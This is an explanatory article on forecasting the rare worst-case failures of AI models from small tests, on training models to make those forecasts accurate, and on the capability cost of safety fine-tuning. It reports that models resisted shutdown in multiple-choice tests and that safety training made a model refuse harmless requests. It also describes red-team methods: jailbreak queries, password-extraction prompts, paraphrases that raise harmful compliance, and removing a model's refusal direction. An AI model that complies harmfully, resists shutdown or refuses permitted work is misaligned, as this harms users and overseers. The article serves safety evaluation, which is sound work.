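# Fine-tuning AI models so that their rare failures can be forecast: the costs to capability and safety

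## Forecasting a model's worst failures from a small test

Before releasing an AI model, its developer runs it on a set of inputs and checks the outputs for failures, such as a leaked password or instructions for making a weapon. The test may contain a few thousand inputs, while the released model may receive billions. A failure that occurs on one input in ten million will therefore almost certainly appear after release without having appeared in the test. Tail forecasting is a statistical method for estimating how bad the worst input in a large deployment will be from how bad the worst few inputs in a small test were.

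Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (later retitled *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*), kept the forecasting method the same and fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) until the forecast was more accurate. Whether that is a good idea depends on what else the training does to the model.

### Why a test misses rare failures

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. On average, the model produces one harmful output a day, but a test of 1,000 such queries has a 99.9% chance of finding none.

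Large developers face the same problem at a larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For one release, they also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% of conversations (about one in 33,000) or more, which was roughly the lowest rate they thought they could detect. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).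 If each of them held one conversation, that failure would happen about a hundred times.

A bigger test helps, but it becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling requires too much computation.

A test can also mislead because a model's answer to the same request can vary. A language model usually picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer on the next try. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least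 once with 74% of them. The model therefore had a small chance of failing on most of the requests it had first refused, and that chance differed from request to request. This makes even an input on which the model did not fail a possible source of evidence about how close it came to failing.

### Risk scores and the tail

A risk score measures that closeness, with higher scores meaning worse. When a model passes a pass/fail test on all 1,000 inputs, every result is the same, but risk scores still rank the inputs and show that some are much closer to failure than others. The highest-scoring inputs make up the tail. A forecast depends on how high those scores are and, just as much, on how far the worst score rises as the test grows from 100 inputs to 1,000 and then to 10,000.

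The developer makes the forecast from a small sample of test inputs called the fit set. A much larger sample, the deployment set, represents real use. In an experiment, researchers also score the deployment set to check the forecast, but a developer cannot make this check before releasing a model. The highest score in the deployment set is the worst-case risk. The forecast error is the forecast of that score minus its actual value, so a negative error means that the forecast underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error.

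### From ten scores to one in a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

1. For each input in the fit set, find p, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. Convert it to a risk score ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms throughout.
2. Rank the scores and keep the top k. Jones and colleagues use k = 10 and ignore the rest.
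3. Estimate how rare each of these scores is. In a fit set of 1,000, the highest score stands for one input in 1,000, and the tenth highest for one in 100. Write S(t) for the share of all inputs that score above t. (For the i-th highest of M scores, Schwarzer and Niekum estimate this share as i/(M + 1) rather than i/M, a small difference.)
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: log S(t) = a t + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
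5. Extend the line to one input in n. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives the tail forecast, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The original paper prints the formula in step 5 with the sign of b reversed. This is a misprint, since the preceding line of the derivation gives the formula above.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum stays below x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, so the chance of exceeding x is very nearly exp(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, a straight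 line in x with slope a = −1/β. Individual scores whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution have approximately the same kind of tail, far enough out.

The score takes the logarithm twice so that a forecast can never exceed 100%. A rising line drawn through the raw probabilities would eventually pass 100%, and a line drawn through log p would eventually pass 0, which is the same limit. The second logarithm removes that limit, so every point on the line converts back to a valid probability, however far the line extends. Failure probabilities of 0.01%, 37% and 99% become scores of about −2.2, 0 and 4.6.

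Jones and colleagues also give a reason to expect a straight tail on this scale. When developers train language models with more data or computation, the logarithm of the model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. That loss is itself a −log p. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one resembles optimisation too, so it may follow a similar law. They offer this as intuition, but it is only an analogy, and the forecasts' results are a better argument for the score.

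For example, suppose a developer fits the line to the top ten scores of a 1,000-prompt test and gets a = −2 and b = −9. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91, so Q = −(6.91 − 9)/(−2) = −1.05, which converts to a failure probability of about 6%. For n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.82, so Q = 2.41 and the failure probability is about 91%.

| One prompt in | Forecast score | Forecast chance of failure on that prompt |
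|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.20 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.05 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.41 | 91% |

With these values the forecast reduces to −log p = 90/√n, the power law behind the method. Every hundredfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by ten. A developer who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably see no failures. But when the same test is properly scored, the forecast is that the next million prompts will include one on which the model fails nine times out of ten.

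Q(n) is a typical level for the worst case, not an upper bound. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the highest of n scores exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, even when Q(n) is forecast exactly. Each score stays below Q(n) with probability 1 − 1/n, and for large n the chance that all of them do is about 37%. A developer who wants an upper bound has to add a margin to the forecast.

Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one output in the whole deployment is a failure. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over enough queries.

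### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries aimed at extracting harmful information. They used fit sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying them. They also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the fit set and used it to estimate the extremes (the log-normal method). This method extrapolates from average behaviour, so the comparison shows whether focusing on the top ten scores improves the forecasts.

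The tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a narrower setting that forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, as the text suggests, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Still, most of the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

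More reassuringly, the tail forecast underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Increasing the fit set from 100 to 1,000 queries also cut the tail forecast's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

For most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. Computing p takes little compute, since a single pass through the model gives it exactly, but a model can express the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues identify this as a weakness. Jones and colleagues had checked on a smaller scale whether it mattered, by drawing 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting how many contained a telltale keyword. The high scores still fell roughly on straight lines in many cases, though not in all.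 Where the worst failure probability was below one half in the fit set and above one half in the deployment set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer for 7,725 paraphrased requests, and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions held up well, but the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the fit set, so this is stronger evidence about the scores than about extrapolation to much larger deployments.

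The other main test measured misaligned actions in ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) as inputs. A failure was choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The tail forecast's average absolute error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Both errors rose, to 14 and 18 points, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the fit set had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the wrong answer.

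None of these tests went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the fit set. Jones and colleagues argue that going from there to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but nobody can score billions of queries to check. A forecast from ten points is also sensitive to which ten the developer happened to draw.

### What has to be true for the line to work

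Schwarzer and Niekum set out two assumptions. The first is that log S(t) approaches a straight line as scores rise. This holds for exponential and gamma distributions but not for a normal distribution, whose log S(t) keeps bending downward, roughly as −t²/2, so a line through the top of a normal sample runs too high when extended. For heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto distribution that economists use for large fortunes, log S(t) bends the other way and the line runs too low. The appeal to extreme value theory is weaker than it first appears, because the maxima of normal samples approach the Gumbel distribution only in the limit of ever larger samples, and a fit set of 1,000 may be far from that limit.

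The second assumption is that the fit set is representative. Its inputs must come from the same source as the deployment inputs, and there must be enough of them to reach the straight part of the tail. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusual kind that the model handles very badly. A fit set of 100 prompts will contain none of these about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. The line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts, which give no information about the unusual kind, so the forecast is too low and nothing in the fit shows it. Changes in how people use the model cause similar errors, and Jones and colleagues did not test for them. People trying to break a model adapt their queries to it, so earlier prompts may not represent later ones.

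### Low risk and predictable risk

With the inputs and the risk score fixed, the shape of the tail depends on the model, so developers can try to straighten a crooked tail by changing the model instead of working around it. Schwarzer and Niekum do this with forecastability training, which fine-tunes the model to minimise the forecast error. Because this training changes the model, it may also affect the model's performance on its main task and its worst-case risk.

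A model's risk can be predictable without being low, so a better forecast does not answer either question. Suppose one model's scores follow the line in the worked example exactly. The forecast failure probability for its worst prompt in a million is 91%, and the true value is also 91%, so the forecast is perfect but the risk is very high. Suppose a second model's worst prompt in a million has a failure probability of 0.1%, while the line through its fit set forecasts one in ten billion. That forecast is too low by seven orders of magnitude, but the second model is far safer than the first.

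The second model's lower risk does not settle the matter, because the developer sees only the forecasts, not the true rates of 91% and 0.1%. The developer holds back the first model because its forecast is 91%, then releases the second because its forecast is one in ten billion, and is lucky that the true rate is only 0.1%. A third model could have exactly the same fit-set scores as the second but fail 91% of the time on its worst prompt, and the test could not distinguish them. This is the argument for wanting predictability in its own right. The argument against is that if ordinary safety training can push every score down far enough, an error of several orders of magnitude no longer matters, and an accurate forecast adds little.

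Training a model to make its forecast more accurate can raise or lower risk. When the forecast is too high, training can close the gap by lowering the forecast or by raising the failure probability on the worst prompts until it matches. Schwarzer and Niekum saw risk rise in this way when they trained a language model without safeguards. The forecast became much more accurate, but the highest failure probability went up. Performance on the main task can also suffer, since the same parameters produce the risky replies and the useful ones. In the extreme case, a model that answered every prompt with the same polite refusal would be safe and easy to forecast, but it would have lost all its performance on the main task.

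## Why a forecast goes wrong and what can be fixed without retraining

A developer whose forecasts are wrong should find out why before changing the model, because some errors come from the forecasting method and take almost no effort to remove. To diagnose the errors, the developer needs a large collection of scored inputs, such as prompts that users sent to an earlier release. The developer splits the collection at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set, makes the tail forecast from the fit set, and compares it with the highest score in the deployment set. Repeating this for a few hundred random splits gives the average error and shows how much the errors vary.

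### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts with different causes:

forecast error = T + C − G + a remainder

T is the rank term, which is sampling noise biased toward overestimation. C is the curvature term, which can be positive or negative. G is the occupancy term, which is the effect of rare inputs missing from the fit set. G is never negative, so subtracting it can only push the forecast toward underestimating the risk.

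These terms are easiest to compare in units of the tail's steepness, s, which is the rise in risk score each time inputs become e (about 2.7) times rarer. On the fitted line, s = −1/a, so s was 0.5 in the earlier worked example, where a = −2.

The rank term remains even when the tail is straight and the fit set is representative. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but in any given sample it could easily be a one-in-500 or a one-in-5,000 score, and the developer cannot tell which. Fitting the line to ten points at slightly wrong positions gives it the wrong slope, and the resulting error grows as the line is extended. These errors depend only on how ranks fall in random samples, so their distribution, in units of s, is the same for every model.

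They do not average out to zero, however. On a log scale, the highest of M scores has an average rarity of about log M + 0.58, which makes it typically 1.8 times as rare as the method assumes. The second-highest score is off by about 0.25, and the tenth by 0.05. The top points therefore sit too close together on the rarity axis, and the line climbs too fast. Jones and colleagues also fit log S as a function of the score and then solve for the score, which gives a faster climb than fitting the score directly when the points scatter. One effect works in the opposite direction, because the forecast estimates the level that one input in N exceeds, and the highest of N scores is on average 0.58 s above that level.

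When the fit uses ten scores, the forecast overestimates on average at every deployment size larger than the fit set. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a bias of +1.0 s for a fit set of 44 and a deployment set of 891. On a straight tail, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. The bias grows with the extrapolation. In the earlier example, which went from 1,000 prompts to a million, it is about 2.3 s, so the average forecast would be right for nearly ten million prompts. A simulation with a million trials closely matched their formula.

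The average forecast is too high, but this bias is small compared with the noise. At sizes 44 and 891, the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 s, so a single forecast can easily be too low.

The curvature term is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail. The forecast is too high if scores climb more slowly further out and too low if they climb faster. For normal and lognormal tails, this error shrinks relative to the rank term as the fit set grows, though perhaps not enough at practical sizes. For Pareto tails, or tails with a hard upper limit, the straight line stays wrong by a comparable amount however large the fit set is.

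### When the fit set misses a rare kind of input

The occupancy term follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose deployment contains common inputs and a rare, riskier kind. Let B be the highest score among the common inputs in the deployment set and R the highest among the rare ones. The worst-case risk is the larger of the two, which equals B + G, where G is the amount, if any, by which R exceeds B. When the fit set holds only common inputs, the line forecasts B, so its error is the ordinary error for common inputs minus G.

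In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, an agent has to cross small grids, and 80 in every 52,000 (0.154%) are full of traps. The probability that a fit set of 96 grids contains no trap-filled grid is (1 − 0.00154)^96, or about 86%. The probability that a deployment set of 1,920 contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00154)^1,920, or about 95%. So in roughly 82% of splits, the developer fits the line without any trap-filled grids and the agent meets at least one in deployment.

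A larger fit set helps, but it has to be about as large as the deployment set. It needs about 1,950 grids to have a 95% chance of including even one trap-filled grid. One is hardly enough, because the line is fitted to the top ten points, and when only one or two of those come from trap-filled grids, the forecast depends heavily on which grids were sampled. The forecast settles once all ten come from trap-filled grids, which takes well over 6,500 grids.

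In another experiment, a language model guards a password against prompts that try to extract it, and about 0.3% of the prompts are far more effective than the rest. Before any forecastability training, for one password and one split, three deployment prompts each had a better than 10% chance of success, and the forecast was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low. The error on that split was larger than on 199 of 200 random splits, but the root-mean-square error over the 200 was still 5.3 orders of magnitude.

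A change in the source of the inputs does similar damage, even without unlucky sampling. When the researchers drew fit sets only from the mildest family of password prompts and deployment sets from the other families, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 (in squared orders of magnitude), and the forecast underestimated the worst case in 67 of 70 tests. Checking that two collections of inputs give similar scores overall does not rule this out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two score distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any amount at the one-in-N level. In their construction, dangerous inputs make up two in every N, which barely changes either measure but is usually enough to determine the maximum.

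### Errors on real prompts

They built both of those experiments so that the fit set would usually miss the rare kind. To test the forecasts on natural inputs, they used eleven openly available models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The inputs were 85,601 English prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They based the risk score on the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive words. For each model, they drew fit sets of 44 prompts and deployment sets of various sizes, 200 times per size, and took the median error.

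For every model, the forecast underestimated the worst case at some deployment sizes. The table gives the ratio of the actual worst probability to the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest too low.

| Qwen3 model | Underestimated by a factor of | Gemma 3 model | Underestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
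| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

The factors show no general trend with model size. The Gemma factors rise from the 1B model upward, but the smallest Gemma model does not fit this pattern, and neither do the Qwen3 models. The figures also look worse than a typical forecast would, since each comes from the model's own worst deployment size and the fit set is tiny, at 44 prompts. Even so, the prompts came from real users, with no rare kind planted among them, and the errors were in the dangerous direction even though the rank term on average pushes the other way.

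Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat conversations in five other ways, and the forecasts mostly erred in the opposite direction. With fit sets of 5,000 and deployment sets of 50,000, the average forecast was too high by 1.85 s for the length of the reply, 2.46 s for a toxicity rating from an automatic classifier, 0.83 s for the average improbability of each token in the reply according to Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.35 s for the probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its reply with an offensive word. The rank term alone accounts for 0.79 s. For the fifth score, the total improbability of the reply, the average forecast was too low by 0.66 s.

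The researchers attribute the larger overestimates to a ceiling on some scores, such as reply length if the system capped it. If the highest deployment scores lie just under the ceiling and the top fit scores lie well below it, the line keeps rising where the scores level off. They call this reverse occupancy. Samples from a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, gave errors in the same direction. The evidence on the real scores is weaker, because the split between curvature and remainder changed with the settings of the estimate, and most of the errors varied too erratically with the size of the fit set to confirm the explanation.

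The offensive-word score helps to explain the contrast, because it is nearly the same score as in the eleven-model measurement and Qwen3-0.6B was one of the eleven. With deployment sets always ten times the size of the fit set, its average error was −2.53 s for fit sets of 1,000, +0.35 s for 5,000 and +3.38 s for 25,000. The last figure may be unreliable, because the researchers sampled with repeats from about 121,000 prompts, and a deployment set of 250,000 cannot go beyond the highest score in that collection. But the sign already reverses between 1,000 and 5,000. A line fitted to a small set is based on fairly ordinary prompts, and deployment then brings much worse ones, whereas a large fit set already includes some of the worst. This effect of fit-set size probably explains much of the contrast, although one measurement used medians at the worst deployment size and the other used averages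 at a fixed ratio. A developer should therefore run the diagnosis at the fit-set size that the real forecasts will use.

### Getting more from the same scores

The next table shows which terms each remedy can affect. The first four rows follow predictions that Schwarzer and Niekum derived from their decomposition, only some of which they tested.

| Remedy | Rank term | Curvature term | Occupancy term |
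|---|---|---|---|
| Different plotting positions | Removes the average, leaves most of the scatter | No effect | No effect |
| More scores in the fit | Usually reduces the scatter | Can increase it | No effect |
| Generalized Pareto fit | Replaces it with a different sampling error | Reduces it if the fitted shape is right | No effect |
| Post-hoc calibration | Removes a steady bias | Removes a steady bias | Removes only the predictable part |
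| Importance sampling over inputs | Replaces the line | Replaces the line | Can find the missing inputs if the search succeeds |
| Importance sampling over outputs | No effect, but gives more accurate scores | No effect | No effect |

A plotting position is the rarity the method assigns to each top score, such as i/(M + 1) for the i-th highest. Changing it requires no retraining. Irving Gringorten derived the rule (i − 0.44)/(M + 0.12) in 1963 for data from a Gumbel distribution, and at the sizes 44 and 891 it changes the bias from +1.0 s to −0.18 s. There is also an exact correction for each number of fitted scores. The developer can keep the usual positions and read the line at a less rare level, in this case about 2.1 inputs in N instead of one in N. This reduces the mean squared error from 10.4 s² to 7.3 s².

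Correcting the bias leaves most of the noise. At these sizes, no forecast that uses only the top ten scores, and shifts and rescales with them, can have a mean squared error below 5.1 s². Schwarzer and Niekum worked out these corrections after their experiments and used the standard positions throughout. Removing the bias also removes an accidental margin, so a developer whose real problem is missed rare inputs would get forecasts even further below the truth.

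Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise much further. For a perfectly straight tail and a deployment set about eight times the size of the fit set, the expected squared error, divided by the squared spread of the scores, falls from 0.74 with ten scores to 0.16 with 50 and 0.018 with 1,000. But using the top 50 scores requires a fit set of at least a few hundred, and including more scores means fitting the line to more ordinary inputs. This did little harm when the score was reply length. As the number of scores rose from 10 to 500, the average error stayed close to the prediction for a straight tail, changing from an overestimate to an underestimate at about 80 scores. When the score was the average improbability of each token, the overestimate grew from 1.13 s to 6.65 s, which the researchers attribute to curvature. Any developer with saved scores can run the same test. If the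 error departs from the straight-tail prediction as more scores are included, that suggests the tail is curved.

If the tail is curved, the developer can fit a generalized Pareto distribution, which describes how far scores exceed a high threshold. The chance that the excess is greater than x is (1 + cx/σ)^(−1/c), where σ sets the spread and c sets the shape. As c approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential, which is the straight-line case. A positive c gives a heavy tail, and a negative c gives a ceiling at σ/|c| above the threshold. However, the developer has to estimate c from the same few scores, and a small error in c leads to a large error in the forecast after a long extrapolation.

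### Why a better formula cannot reveal a missing kind

None of these formulas can correct the occupancy term. Suppose that two models have identical scores on common inputs, and that the highest score overall in each comes from a rare kind of input but is higher by D in the second model. A fit set of common inputs gives the same scores for both models, so any formula returns the same forecast for both, and that forecast must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. This applies to a straight line, a generalized Pareto curve or a neural network trained to forecast. Scores on common inputs may still carry some information about the rare ones, but a developer who has never scored the rare kind cannot check whether they do.

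The developer therefore needs information from elsewhere, and an assumption is the easiest kind to get. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the source of the fit set, the developer can forecast for ρN inputs instead of N. With ρ = 10 and s = 0.5, this raises the forecast by about 1.15. The forecast is as noisy as before, and the developer has to choose ρ from knowledge of how people will use the model.

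Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, as real queries arrive, to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This provides better information, but a new kind of input enters the data only after users have sent it to the released model.

### Learning from earlier errors

Post-hoc calibration corrects forecasts without changing the model. The developer collects task sets (collections of related inputs, such as all the prompts that attack one password) for which both the forecast and the actual worst score are known, and uses least squares to find the numbers α and β that make α × forecast + β closest to the actual scores. The developer then uses the same α and β to correct the forecast for each new task set. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted them on 33 passwords and applied them to seven others.

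Calibration removes any part of the error that is constant or proportional to the forecast, including much of the rank bias and any curvature that the task sets share. It can even correct for a missing kind of input if the omission has the same effect every time. When the fit sets contained only the mildest password prompts, calibration cut the average squared error from 13.8 to 1.2, because nearly every forecast was too low for the same reason.

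Calibration fails when the gap varies unpredictably. Two passwords might get the same forecast from their common prompts even though the best rare prompt extracts the first 40% of the time and the second 1% of the time. A correction based only on the forecast would be the same for both. On the toxic WildChat prompts, calibration divided the squared error by 1.4 to 4.3, depending on the model and the random split of the task sets, while a constant shift alone divided it by 1.1 to 2.0. Calibration also helped less than forecastability training in the two controlled tests.

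A low error after calibration can also mislead. If α is near zero, the calibrated forecast is almost constant and cannot distinguish a safe task set from a dangerous one. Such a forecast can still have a low error. In a version of the password test where the worst prompt almost always succeeded, a constant prediction of 100% had squared errors of 0.017, 0.009 and 0.639 for three sizes of model. For a fourth size, on which the attacks had mostly failed, the same prediction had a squared error of 195.6.

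### Searching for the rare inputs

In importance sampling, the developer looks for the missing inputs directly by drawing from a distribution in which failures are more common than in real use. The developer then weights each failure to correct for the difference. If an input is 100 times as likely under this distribution as in real use, a failure on it counts as 1/100 of a failure. The average of the weighted failures over many samples estimates the true failure rate.

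*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on three very small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and each method had to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no cases. The paper's two importance-sampling methods used the model's gradients to find input tokens that made the target more likely. One changed each position independently, while the other changed a whole input step by step and could pick up interactions between positions.

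Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations were less accurate overall than importance sampling, but both approaches beat plain sampling. The more elaborate extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair, so it can turn 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

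However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the failure, and Wu and Hilton point out that this is at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, where developers look for harmful inputs to train against. When the search fails, the estimate is zero, which is the most dangerous answer for a rare catastrophe. Their scoring rule could not handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer would not have those probabilities, and it introduces a scoring rule that accepts zeros. It also adapts multilevel splitting, an older method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. The adapted version works on a language model's activations instead of its input text,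 and it avoided many of the zeros. By error measures that treat over- and underestimates about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tended to overestimate.

The activation methods partly avoid the limit on formulas because they use information from inside the model as well as its scores. But they rest on assumptions about how activations behave in the tail, and these tests covered at most four layers. Importance sampling over inputs also requires the exact probability of each input in real use, which is easy to calculate for random tokens but unavailable for users' prompts. Both approaches estimate how often a failure occurs across all inputs, whereas the tail forecast estimates how bad the worst single input will be.

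Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and apply importance sampling to the model's answers. They find a direction associated with refusing in the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing that direction while it writes. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can mix the two or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

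On five openly available models, estimates from 1,000 answers per request by the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 by the original. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates include any mistakes made by the AI judge that decides which answers are harmful.

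This gives the developer better risk scores for the inputs already in the fit set, but it adds no new inputs. Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about five in a trillion, but it was 0.15% for the riskiest rewording. In a check on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings. A fit set can therefore miss a dangerous input that differs from a safe one only in its wording.

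Another objection to importance sampling, from Schwarzer and Niekum, is that it works by provoking failures, and severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The danger depends on what the model can do. A harmful answer does little damage if only an automatic judge reads it, but an agent that can run code or spend money might do real damage unless the developer has isolated the test properly. The developer also has to keep the unsafe version of the model secure. Jones and colleagues are more relaxed about searching for failures. They think it rests on different assumptions from forecasting, and that developers can make better decisions by weighing the two methods against each other.

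Forecastability training also needs rare examples, because its task sets have to include them. In the password experiment, at least, the researchers could calculate the probability of a leak for each prompt without having the model write out the password.

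## What ordinary safety fine-tuning costs

Direct risk minimization is an alternative to improving the forecast. The developer fine-tunes the model to lower its risk scores, without regard to the forecast, and aims to make it so safe that forecast errors hardly matter. Schwarzer and Niekum use this method as the baseline for forecastability training. Most developers already do some safety training before a release, and researchers have measured how much it reduces a model's other abilities.

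### The alignment tax

The older name for this loss is the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later did the first comprehensive study. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward replies that people prefer, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Merging models by combining their weights was the best remedy they tried, but some of the loss remained.

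The survey defines the "safety tax" as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. The evidence doesn't show that the loss is inevitable, but it can be very large in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of safety fine-tuning on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. All three started from the same Qwen model but had different reasoning training. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies, drawn from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and depends on the request. The harmful score is the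 percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful test questions that an automatic moderator judged harmful.

The table gives the results for s1.1. AIME24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
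| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate on all three benchmarks than the original Qwen model was before the reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Its ten-point drop on AIME24 is only three of 30 questions, so its drops of 14 questions on GPQA and 21 on MATH500 are better evidence that accuracy fell.

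Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points, while the harmful score fell from 50.7% to 6.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, but its harmful score fell only to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The researchers suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which therefore resembled the smaller model's own writing.

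A careful developer would probably lose less than this. The training data contained only harmful requests, so the model got no practice at answering ordinary questions. Some of the loss may also come from the model refusing harmless questions rather than losing the ability to answer them. When Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model on DirectRefusal, it refused about half of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They think the same stock refusals explain why the wording of its answers to mathematics problems changed so much. A refused mathematics problem counts as wrong, but a habit of refusing should be easier to undo than a lost ability.

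### Defining the cost

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with parameters θ on a set of reasoning tasks, and let θ₀ be the parameters just before safety training. The change in reasoning performance is J(θ) − J(θ₀), and the safety tax is the size of the drop, if there is one:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

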